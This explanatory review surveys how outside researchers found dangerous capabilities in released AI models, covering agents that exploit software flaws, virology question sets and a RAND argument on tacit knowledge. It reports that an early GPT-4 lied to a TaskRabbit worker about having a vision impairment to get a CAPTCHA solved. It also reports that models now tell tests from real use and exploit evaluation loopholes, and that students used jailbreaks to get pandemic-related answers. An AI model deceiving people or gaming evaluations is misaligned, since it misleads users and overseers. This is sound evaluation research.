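# Dangerous capabilities of deployed AI models found by outside researchers, 2023–2025

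## What it means to find a dangerous capability after release

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 to the public in March 2023. Just over a year later, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that GPT-4 could exploit software flaws that were already public but still unpatched on some systems.

The four authors were computer scientists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who used the model through the interface OpenAI sells to software developers. Between 2023 and 2025, other academics, security companies, news outlets, rival laboratories and governments reported that released models could also help with hazardous biology, change people's minds or deceive. Such reports are easy to misread because "the model did something dangerous" can describe three different findings, and because the results depend heavily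 on the testers' methods.

### Capability, safeguard failure and tendency

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would materially help a person cause serious harm. A safeguard failure occurs when a model complies with a harmful request that its developer meant it to refuse, whether or not the answer would help anyone. A tendency, or propensity, is what a model does when nobody has asked it for the harmful thing. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an example of each in its system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and its pre-release testing.

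In a demonstration, OpenAI gave the launch version of GPT-4 a piece of program code and asked it to find security flaws. The model listed five, including one that would let an attacker insert commands into the database. Such a list is useful to a programmer fixing the code or an attacker trying to break in, and the request gave the model no reason to refuse.

In the example of a safeguard failure, OpenAI asked the model for an antisemitic message worded so that Twitter would not remove it. The launch version refused the other harmful requests published with this one, but it answered this one with a stiffly polite statement of dislike for people who follow Judaism. Refusal training had failed, but a bigot could have written the same message without the model.

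The example of a tendency comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside group to which OpenAI gave early access. In one of ARC's tests, an early version of GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model, which ARC had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should make up an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. OpenAI's account mentions no instruction to lie. However, a tendency depends on how often a model does something and under what conditions, and this is one exchange from a set of examples that OpenAI calls cherry-picked.

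*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published two months after GPT-4's release, distinguishes capability from propensity and counts a model's resistance to malicious users as propensity. Refusals are worth separating from both, because OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after the training that, among other things, taught it to refuse. If dangerous knowledge is like exam knowledge in this respect, which exams cannot settle, refusal training hides an ability without removing it. How often a model refuses would then not show whether it has dangerous abilities.

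Researchers disagree about how much concern a capability alone should cause. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that showing a system can complete a task is poor evidence of when it will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether the way it is deployed would allow the harm. These two positions are compatible, since the first is about how cautious a developer should be before release and the second is about how much harm to predict afterwards.

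### What OpenAI reported at launch

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before launching it. The company brought in more than 50 experts, who tried to get early versions and versions with unfinished safeguards to behave harmfully.

The outside security specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough for it to take in at once, but that it "performed poorly at building exploits". OpenAI judged it no better than existing tools at scouting a network, exploiting flaws or moving around inside, and worse at finding new flaws. GPT-4 did better at phishing, drafting realistic messages when given background on a target, but it struggled with factual work such as compiling a list of targets.

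OpenAI tested GPT-4 on biological weapons together with nuclear, radiological and chemical ones. Testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI thought the information was most useful to people without formal scientific training. But many answers were vague or impractical, longer answers were more likely to contain errors, and the testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough for someone to acquire such a weapon, because they would also need restricted materials and laboratory equipment.

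The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) noted that OpenAI had published few specific examples on weapons. It quoted Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI researcher credited with that part of the testing, who explained that the aim was to inform good-faith readers without informing bad actors. That aim is reasonable, but it left outsiders with little evidence for checking OpenAI's conclusions.

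ARC ran a still narrower test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and gather resources on its own, and found the versions it had ineffective at this. But ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples ARC chose), and it never had the final version, which OpenAI said had improvements relevant to the weaknesses ARC had seen. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and testing the final version.

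### Why abilities come to light later

Elicitation is researchers' term for the prompts, tools and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out what a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a capability claim without its elicitation "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". One well-documented success shows that the model can do the task in that set-up, whereas a failure shows only that these testers did not get the model to do it with the tools and time they had.

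Outside evaluators often have very little time to test a model before release. OpenAI's six months were long compared with what they have had since. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the testing organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. After release there is no deadline, and far more people are testing the model. In July 2023, OpenAI opened GPT-4 to every paying customer of its developer interface and wrote in *GPT-4 API general availability* that millions of developers had asked for access since March.

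After a model is released, some people find better ways to use it. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out intermediate steps could significantly improve its performance. Shevlane and colleagues call such unnoticed abilities a "capability overhang". In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much more computing power a developer would have had to spend on training to match the improvement from each technique. Most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold, while fine-tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training. These estimates are based on other people's benchmark results rather than new experiments, and a technique that helps on one task may not help on another. But they suggest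 that a model's abilities at launch are a poor guide to its abilities two years later, even if its developer never changes it.

For attacks on software, the most important way to extend a language model is to make it an agent, by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. The model proposes an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. An agent can therefore type a command that a chatbot could only suggest, read the error message and try something else. Fang and colleagues needed only 91 lines of code to build theirs. OpenAI knew before launch that tools mattered, because one of its testers had connected GPT-4 to literature search, a chemical database and a purchasing check, and used them to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. But no developer can try every combination of model and tools that customers will build.

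Other abilities go unnoticed because nobody tests for them. OpenAI left fine-tuning and image input out of the scope of its 2023 system card. It also acknowledged that its testers came mostly from English-speaking Western countries, and that how it recruited them probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI firms.

The model on sale also changes over time. In November 2023 OpenAI launched a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which it described as more capable than GPT-4. Fang and colleagues probably tested this newer model, because the knowledge cutoff they give for their model, 6 November 2023, matches the preview's version number. They ran most of their tests in January 2024, according to Axios' *AI models inch closer to hacking on their own*. The year on sale therefore applies to GPT-4 as a product but probably not to the exact model tested, which may have been public for only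 about two months. The contrast with OpenAI's assessment of exploits at launch may also be partly due to a better model, as well as to the added tools.

Testing before release has since become harder in a way that more time would not fix. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before deployment.

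### What outsiders can reach

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) sorts access by how much of the system a tester can see. With black-box access, a tester can write inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings. With white-box access, a tester can see everything, including the weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) and the internal activity as the model runs, and can also fine-tune the model.

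A customer who pays for a model through an app or a programming interface has black-box access, which is enough to ask questions, build an agent, run a trial with human volunteers or count refusals. But Charnock and colleagues point out that a commercial product's safeguards can hide the upper limit of what the model can do, and that usage caps may leave a tester with too few runs for a statistically sound result. The developer can also update or withdraw the model, which makes the experiment hard to repeat. Daniel Kang, one of the Illinois researchers, told Axios that their work technically broke GPT-4's terms of service and could have got them banned, although OpenAI had been responsive to their reports. The company asked them not to publish their prompts.

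Open weights remove most of these obstacles. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it as many times as they like, keep a fixed copy for others to check, and fine-tune it. Testers can train away the refusals to see what the model is able to do, but criminals can do the same, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Testers still lack information about the model's history, such as its training data or the developer's own test results, unless the developer publishes it. Testing the downloaded model also doesn't establish how it behaves inside a company's app, where filters may screen inputs and outputs.

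This difference in access matters most for measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test of uplift on questions relevant to creating a biological threat. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to work with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a research version of GPT-4o trained to answer without refusing. The difference between the internet group and the GPT-4o group measures the uplift from the product as sold, while the difference between the two GPT-4o groups suggests how much help the refusals prevent. An outsider with a paid account can make the first comparison but lacks the refusal-free version needed for the second, and so may attribute low uplift to a weak model when refusals are the cause.

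### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have gathered evidence on released models in seven main ways, and they differ in which of the three findings they can support.

| Kind of evidence | What the researchers do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Agent experiments | Give a model tools and a task, such as attacking software in a closed test environment | Capability: whether the model can carry out the steps itself in that environment |
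| Question sets | Score a model's answers against those of human experts | Capability: whether the model has the knowledge, though not whether a person could act on it |
| Human trials | Assign people at random to work with or without a model | Uplift: whether the model improves what people achieve on the task in the trial |
| Refusal tests | Send harmful requests and count how many the model answers | Safeguard failure: how often refusals give way, but not how useful the answers are |
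| Live observation | Record what models do, or what people do with them, outside the laboratory | Capability or tendency in real conditions, usually with little control over other causes |
| Staged scenarios | Put a model in an invented situation that gives it an opening to deceive or to escape control | Tendency: whether the behaviour can occur there, but not how common it is in ordinary use |
| Documentary records | Compare company documents, policy changes and incident databases | Response: what developers and trackers wrote down and when, but not whether a capability claim is correct |

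## Experiments in which agents attacked software

Between February and June 2024, Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois published three experiments on agents that attack software, the second of which tested GPT-4 on publicly known flaws. In each experiment, the researchers set up a private copy of flawed software, connected a model to tools and told it to break in without human help. They gave the agent five attempts at each target and counted the target as beaten if any attempt worked. They used this measure, called pass at 5, because an attacker has to succeed only once. The success rate for individual attempts is lower, and it determines what an attack costs.

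### Mock websites

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) first tested an agent on websites they had built with 15 flaws. They rated four of the flaws easy, six medium and five hard. The agent had a web browser, a command line, a Python interpreter and six public documents about hacking websites. The researchers instructed it to be creative and to change strategy when one failed, but did not tell it which flaw to look for. For each flaw, the agent had ten minutes to reach a set goal, such as stealing private user data.

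The researchers tested ten models this way: GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models, the largest of them the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. GPT-4 reached the goal on 11 of the 15 flaws (73%) and in 43% of individual attempts. GPT-3.5 reached it on one flaw and the open-weight models on none. OpenAI's interface did not block the attacks, so the researchers had no refusals to get around. GPT-4's score depended heavily on the documents and detailed instructions it was given. Without them, its score fell to 13%, not far above GPT-3.5's.

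The same month, Chris Rohlf (2024) published a sceptical review, *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*. Rohlf, a former web application tester, pointed out that programs such as sqlmap and Burp already find and exploit the same kinds of flaws by brute force, and that Fang and colleagues had not compared their agent with any of them. They had also described the mock sites in too little detail for anyone to judge how realistic the sites were, and one step in a published attack made Rohlf suspect that the agent could read the sites' source code.

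He also gave weight to a side experiment, in which the researchers tested the agent on about 50 real websites that looked old and neglected. It found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information. That is few, but nobody knows how many of the sites had flaws.

### Flaws with a public description

The April study used real software instead of home-made sites. Fang and colleagues took 14 of their 15 flaws from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each disclosed flaw a number and a short description. The last came from an academic paper, and they included it because thieves had used a form of it to steal $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. The flaws were in websites, Python packages and a program for managing containers, which keep pieces of software isolated from one another. Eight of the 15 were rated "high" or "critical" in severity.

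Many descriptions of one-day vulnerabilities give no instructions for exploiting them, so an attacker often still has to work out the attack.

Fang and colleagues tested the same ten models as in February, along with two free vulnerability scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, on 15 flaws. The agent had a browser, a command line, a file editor, a code interpreter and web search. The researchers checked by hand whether each attack had worked. Given the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) and succeeded in 40% of individual attempts. The other nine models and both scanners exploited none.

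GPT-4's two failures may have had little to do with its hacking ability. In one case, the agent could not navigate the application's menus. In the other, the detailed description of the flaw was in Chinese, while the agent's instructions were in English. GPT-4 exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after its knowledge cutoff, so it can't have copied those attacks from its training data.

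Fang and colleagues then ran GPT-4 on the same targets without the CVE descriptions. It exploited one of the 15 flaws (7%).

### Why 87% and 7% measure different abilities

Without a description of roughly what is wrong, the agent has to find the flaw before it can build a working attack. The targets stayed the same, so the drop from 87% to 7% reflects the loss of the description. Fang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. The 87% rate applies to the period between the announcement of a flaw and the installation of the patch, and the 7% rate applies to flaws that nobody has pointed out to the attacker.

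Finding is not the whole of the difference, however. Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the correct flaw in a third of cases, or five of the 15, but it exploited only one of those five. If it had exploited them at the rate it achieved with descriptions, it would have managed about four. So the description probably also helped with the attack itself. (Fang and colleagues add that GPT-4 found 55.6% of the flaws published after its cutoff. That doesn't fit their other numbers, since five of 11 is 45%.)

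Without a description, the agent kept trying, taking 21 actions on average, compared with 24 when it had one. But it tended to choose one type of attack and try variations on it without going back to try another type.

Fifteen targets is a small sample. The Wilson interval is a standard way of turning a count of successes into a range of plausible underlying rates, and it copes better than simpler formulas with small samples and with rates near 0% or 100%. For $k$ successes in $n$ trials, its limits are

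$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \pm z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 13 successes in 15 this gives (14.92 ± 3.22) / 18.84, or about 62% to 96%. For one success in 15 it gives (2.92 ± 2.70) / 18.84, or about 1% to 30%.

The two ranges are far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The exact figure of 87% is much less certain, and a safer claim is that GPT-4 could exploit most flaws of this kind. A model that scored zero out of 15 could still have a true success rate of up to about 20%.

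The researchers chose the 15 flaws themselves, and two of the flaws share a CVE number, so the sample does not meet the formula's requirement of independent random draws from a larger population. The interval therefore reflects chance variation but not bias in the choice of flaws.

### Objections to the April study

Rohlf also reviewed this study, in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024). His main objection was that the agent had web search. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them a few lines long, with links in the US government's vulnerability database, so the agent could have looked them up. If it did, the description helped largely by telling the agent what to search for, which would explain part of the gap between 87% and 7%. The model's knowledge cutoff doesn't rule this out, because a search engine also returns pages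 published after it.

Rohlf gave GPT-4 a CVE description but no internet access. The model failed to write a working exploit because the description left out a detail that the public exploits include. This trial was informal, whereas Fang and colleagues gave an agent with tools five attempts at each of 15 flaws. But they did not publish the agent's logs, which would show whether it had copied the attacks.

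Rohlf accepted that GPT-4 was useful for joining existing pieces of code and automating tedious work, and an agent that fetches, adapts and runs a public exploit does save an attacker labour. But he denied that the study showed a model devising its own exploits, and on the published evidence he was right.

Rohlf also thought the sample was misleading. Thousands of CVEs appear every year, and the researchers kept only those they could reproduce, which he suspected were the simple ones. Fang and colleagues had disclosed this filter, explaining that the vulnerable version of closed-source software is usually impossible to rebuild and that many open-source vulnerabilities have missing components or vague descriptions. These are good reasons for the filter, but they don't make the sample more representative.

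Fang and colleagues withheld their prompts from general release at OpenAI's request but offered them to people who asked, and argued that withholding such details is normal practice. Rohlf disagreed, replying that criminals should be assumed to have similar tools already, so secrecy mostly hinders defenders and prevents others from checking the results.

The comparisons were also weak. Several of the open-weight models had only 7 billion parameters, and the researchers tested no leading model from any company other than OpenAI. They had picked the same models as in February so that the results would be comparable. The scanners' score of zero is hardly a meaningful result, because the researchers could not run them on several of the targets, such as the Python packages. The researchers also acknowledged that these scanners cannot carry out an attack on their own. Fang and colleagues suggested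 that GPT-4's lead might be an "emergent capability", one that appears only in larger models, but added that this needed more investigation.

### Teams of agents

In June 2024 the group tried to fix the agent's tendency to persist with one type of attack by dividing the work among several agents (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, 2024). A planning agent explores the website and identifies what looks promising. A manager agent then picks from six others, most of them specialists in one type of web attack, and passes on the results of earlier attempts.

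The first version of the study covered 15 flaws and reported a success rate of 53%, according to *AutoPentest* (2025), a paper on a later system of the same kind. The revised version, by Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), has the same title but covers 14 flaws and reports 42%. Zhu and colleagues published the study at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

In the revised version, all 14 flaws were in open-source web software and became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff. Each agent had a browser, a command line, file tools and a few documents. Two also had an existing security program, either ZAP or sqlmap. This time Zhu and colleagues made sure that the agents did not search for the flaws online, so Rohlf's main objection does not apply to this result. The researchers supplied necessary information such as a user account, so in some attacks the agents could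 already log in to the site.

Using GPT-4, the team of agents exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts and succeeded in 18% of individual attempts. A single GPT-4 agent without descriptions of the flaws had half the success rate within five attempts and less than a quarter of the success rate per attempt. When Zhu and colleagues kept the specialist agents but called on them at random, the success rate within five attempts fell to a sixth. Every setup used the same model, so the improvement came from how the researchers organised the agents. There were only 14 targets, though, so the 95% confidence interval for the 42% figure is roughly 21% to 67%.

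ZAP and Metasploit again scored zero. So did Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two open-weight models far stronger than those in the earlier studies. But Llama refused 31% of the time, so its score is partly due to safeguards and doesn't establish that it lacked the ability.

The term "zero-day" in the title could mislead readers, because it normally means a flaw not yet known to those who could fix it, as *AutoPentest* notes in questioning the term. Every flaw in this study already had a CVE number. In *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) wrote that the models were not finding new vulnerabilities. Zhu and colleagues had shown that agents could rediscover flaws that other people had found, in software that the researchers knew to be exploitable, whereas someone looking for new flaws can't be sure that there are any to find.

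### What the attacks cost

The group estimated costs in all three studies by dividing the average price of an attempt by the share of attempts that succeeded.

| | Mock websites, February 2024 | One-day flaws with descriptions, April 2024 | Undescribed flaws, June 2024 (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-4's success within five attempts | 73% | 87% | 42% |
| GPT-4's success per attempt | 43% | 40% | 18% |
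| Cost per attempt | $4.19 | $3.52 | $4.39 |
| Cost per success | $9.81 | $8.80 | $24.40 |
| Researchers' estimate for a human expert | $80 | $25 | $75 |

The estimates of what a human expert would cost are uncertain because they rest on a wage of about $50 an hour and on the researchers' own guesses at how long the work takes. In February they assumed that an expert would need five attempts of 20 minutes each, but in April they assumed a single half-hour. If one 20-minute attempt were enough, it would cost about $17, and February's eightfold saving would fall to less than twofold. The researchers warned that their estimates were rough and that the June ones did not cover a complete real-world attack. It probably matters more that a person can run many copies of an agent at once, while experts are hard to hire.

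### CVE-Bench and larger samples

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test with 40 flaws. It comes from Kang's group again, so it is not an independent check, but its design addresses some of the complaints about the earlier studies. The researchers considered every CVE published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and kept those in free, open-source web applications that they could reproduce. All 40 had critical severity scores. A program graded the attacks by checking for eight kinds of damage, such as stolen data or an unauthorised administrator login.

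Three agent designs used GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model: one from a benchmark of hacking competitions, an improved version of the agent teams, and AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent. Each had five attempts at every target, with at most 30 rounds of action per attempt.

The published results conflict. The abstract gives a best score of 13%, while the results section gives 13% without descriptions and 25% with them. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which collects published scores on the benchmark, lists 10% and 12.5%. All of these are far below April's 87%. Even the highest, 25% (ten flaws out of 40), has a 95% interval of about 14% to 40%, entirely below April's interval of 62% to 96%. Scores would fall like this if the April flaws were unusually easy or if the agent had relied on exploits from the internet. But the model, the agents, the time limits and the grading also changed, so the comparison can't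 show which explanation is right.

CVE-Bench also lends some support to Rohlf's point about existing tools. When the agent teams had no description of the vulnerability, about two-thirds of their successes were break-ins to a database, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the existing tool sqlmap. In one run, sqlmap confirmed the flaw, and the supervising agent then instructed its specialist agents to write the attack themselves. They failed 12 times before going back to sqlmap, which extracted the whole database.

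Newer models have since surpassed these scores. According to *CyberEvolver*, OpenAI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the original version of the benchmark. OpenAI tested its own model, on 34 of the 40 tasks, and auditors later found problems with the original grading that led to two revisions. But only very large grading errors could account for a rise from around 10% to 90%, and at least part of it must reflect better models and agents.

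Finding unfamiliar flaws remained harder for models released around the end of 2025. *ZeroDayBench* tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could find and repair 22 new critical flaws in open-source code, and none could yet do so on its own. The benchmark tests defence, and an agent that finds a flaw can still fail by repairing it badly, so the results do not show how often attacks by these models would succeed.

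### Where the ability stands in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. This fits Rohlf's view that GPT-4 was stringing together simple, known attacks better than the idea that it was already a capable hacker in 2024. But Rohlf was writing about the models available then, and the newer results are much stronger.

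AISI's basic tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real intrusion links many steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which the attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16. Performance was still rising at the largest computing budget AISI allowed, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

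The simulated network was also an easy target because it had no defenders watching it and lacked common defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had been given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May, Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could easily be chance, since each score comes from only ten attempts. Its results on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, are better evidence of progress, because it failed to complete the attack in April but completed it in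 three of ten attempts in May.

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, but that it is unclear whether a new, faster trend has begun. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *The AI Security Landscape* that current abilities follow a long-standing trend and are not an unexpected jump. Two models are too few to decide between these views, but even AISI's slower estimate implies that task length more than doubles each year.

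Open-weight models, which scored zero in all three Illinois studies, have also gained on closed models. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model it had tested on cyber tasks, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind. On the narrower tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6.

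## Question sets that compare models with biology experts

To find out whether chatbots could help someone make a dangerous virus, outside researchers began by asking the models questions and judging the answers. They could not ask volunteers to make one, whereas Fang and colleagues could test hacking directly by letting an agent attack a private copy of a website and checking whether it got in.

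### Two demonstrations from 2023

Four weeks after GPT-4's release, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described an agent that could plan and run chemistry experiments. The three Carnegie Mellon University chemists connected GPT-4 to web search, equipment manuals, a code interpreter and a liquid-handling robot. They gave the agent a set of reagents and asked for two standard reactions. It chose suitable reagents and wrote the robot's instructions, then fixed an error in them by consulting the manual. Chemical analysis confirmed that both reactions had formed the intended products.

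The chemists then gave the agent 11 prompts about illegal drugs and known chemical weapons. It offered a synthesis plan for four of them (36%) and refused seven, five of them only after looking up the substance online. The chemists carried out none of the plans, so the test shows that the agent's safeguards often failed, but not whether its plans would have worked. In the later journal version, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, they called the system "(semi-)autonomous" and put the misuse test in the supplement.

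That June, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described a class exercise at MIT in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Students without a scientific background had an hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. They worked with instructors in three groups of three or four, using GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open models. The chatbots named four viruses that might cause a pandemic, explained in outline how scientists make such viruses from synthetic DNA, and pointed to published protocols. They also suggested how someone without laboratory skills might get others to do the work. The chatbots gave most answers without objection. Two groups used well-known jailbreaks (wordings that get a model past its refusals) when a chatbot refused, and the third group met no refusals.

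Soice and colleagues described this as a qualitative classroom exercise, without repeated prompts or detailed records. They accepted that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. One of the four viruses would certainly cause a pandemic if released, but non-scientists could not make it, and the chatbots had missed a requirement for making it. The other three were unlikely to cause one even if released deliberately. Soice and colleagues also predicted that language models would make pandemic viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them. The exercise is weak evidence for this prediction, since it lasted an hour and the chatbots directed students to papers that were already published.

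Neither study had a control group, because neither set out to measure uplift. The chemists wanted to show that their system worked and to see which requests it would refuse. The MIT exercise was a class, and its organisers published the results because they found them worrying. Without a group that used only a search engine, readers cannot tell how much the models added. The MIT students could also use search engines on their own devices, and they had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics. The chemistry agent took much of its information from the web, where a chemist might have found it too.

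*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review co-written by Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere, found that research on AI and biological risk was often speculative or limited in its methods. It concluded that, on the available evidence, the language models of the time posed no immediate risk.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which did include a human comparison. Its 322 questions are about practical problems in virus research. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott describe the test in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). The researchers developed the questions with 57 virologists, who based many of them on problems from their own experiments. A typical question describes an experiment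 that has gone wrong, often with an image, and asks which of several factors matter. The test covers methods that could be used for both medicine and misuse but leaves out openly hazardous material.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, virologists with PhD-level training wrote and validated the questions, which they designed to be "Google-proof", meaning that the answers are hard to find with a web search. Such problems rarely have a textbook solution. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that each scenario represents a few virologists' consensus on the right way to solve the problem. A competent specialist who prefers a different approach might therefore be marked wrong.

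The scoring is also strict, because a correct answer must include exactly the right options. A question with five options has 31 possible answers if at least one option is right, so random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. A virologist who recognises most of the relevant factors but misses one scores nothing for that question. Both people and models can therefore score low despite getting most of the options right.

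Virologists answered questions in their own sub-fields that they had neither written nor reviewed. With internet access, they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, released the same month, scored 43.8% on the test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%.

### What a percentile against experts means

Setting 43.8% beside 22.1% is not quite fair, since each virologist answered only questions in one field. The researchers therefore also compared each model with each virologist on the questions that this virologist had answered. If $e_i$ is the score of expert $i$, $m_i$ is the model's score on the same questions and $N$ is the number of experts, the model's percentile is essentially

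$$\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[m_i > e_i]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the model scored higher than the expert and 0 if it did not.

Suppose two virologists take the test. The first gets five of 20 questions right, and the model gets eight of the same 20. The second gets six of 15 right, and the model gets five of the same 15. The model outscored one of the two experts, which puts it at the 50th percentile.

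On this measure, GPT-4o outscored 53% of the experts, Gemini 1.5 Pro 67%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81%, OpenAI's o1 89% and o3 94%. (Hendrycks and Hiscott give 95% for o3.) Each virologist was compared with the models on questions in the field they knew best. But the virologists who took the test may not be typical of the profession, and the percentages don't show how large the margins were. An expert who answered only a few questions could also finish above or below a model by luck.

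A percentile also doesn't show the model's breadth. Each virologist was tested on one specialty, while the model was tested on all of their specialties. Someone working alone could use the model for advice that would otherwise require several specialists.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model to beat the median expert, was released to the public in February 2024, 14 months before anyone published the comparison. The ability went unnoticed during that time because no suitable test existed. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post about the test, treats this delay as a reason for more rigorous assessment before launch.

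On other tests, models' results against experts are more mixed. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models from November 2022 to April 2025 on eight biology tests, ten times each. On the VCT questions that need no image, the best score rose more than fourfold over the period, and o3 did about twice as well as the virologists. But Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite two tests of general laboratory protocols on which models had only come close to experts. On one, o3 scored 78% and experts 79%; on the other, o4-mini scored 34% and experts 38%. The VCT result was more alarming, and it was the one the OECD's incident monitor recorded, in *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025).

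### RAND's argument about tacit knowledge

People who doubt that chatbots could help anyone make a biological weapon often point to tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by practice. If laboratory work depends on it, a novice with perfect written instructions would still fail.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* that this is falsely reassuring. RAND, a US policy research organisation, released their paper as a preprint in June 2025 and in final form in December. They argued that safety assessments wrongly assume that biological weapons require tacit knowledge, and that these assessments rely on benchmarks that overlook how models could help both novices and people who already have skills.

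Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for an attack in 2011. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary by a writer at the University of Virginia, summarises their analysis of the case. The bomber had no scientific training and relied heavily on online sources, yet he chose between alternative methods and repeatedly solved unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory handling of animal viruses. They also reviewed attempts to document how scientists construct viruses, which suggested to them that text can convey how to do these tasks. They concluded that so-called tacit knowledge breaks down into smaller abilities, such as obtaining materials or carrying out a procedure, and that a model can give written guidance for each.

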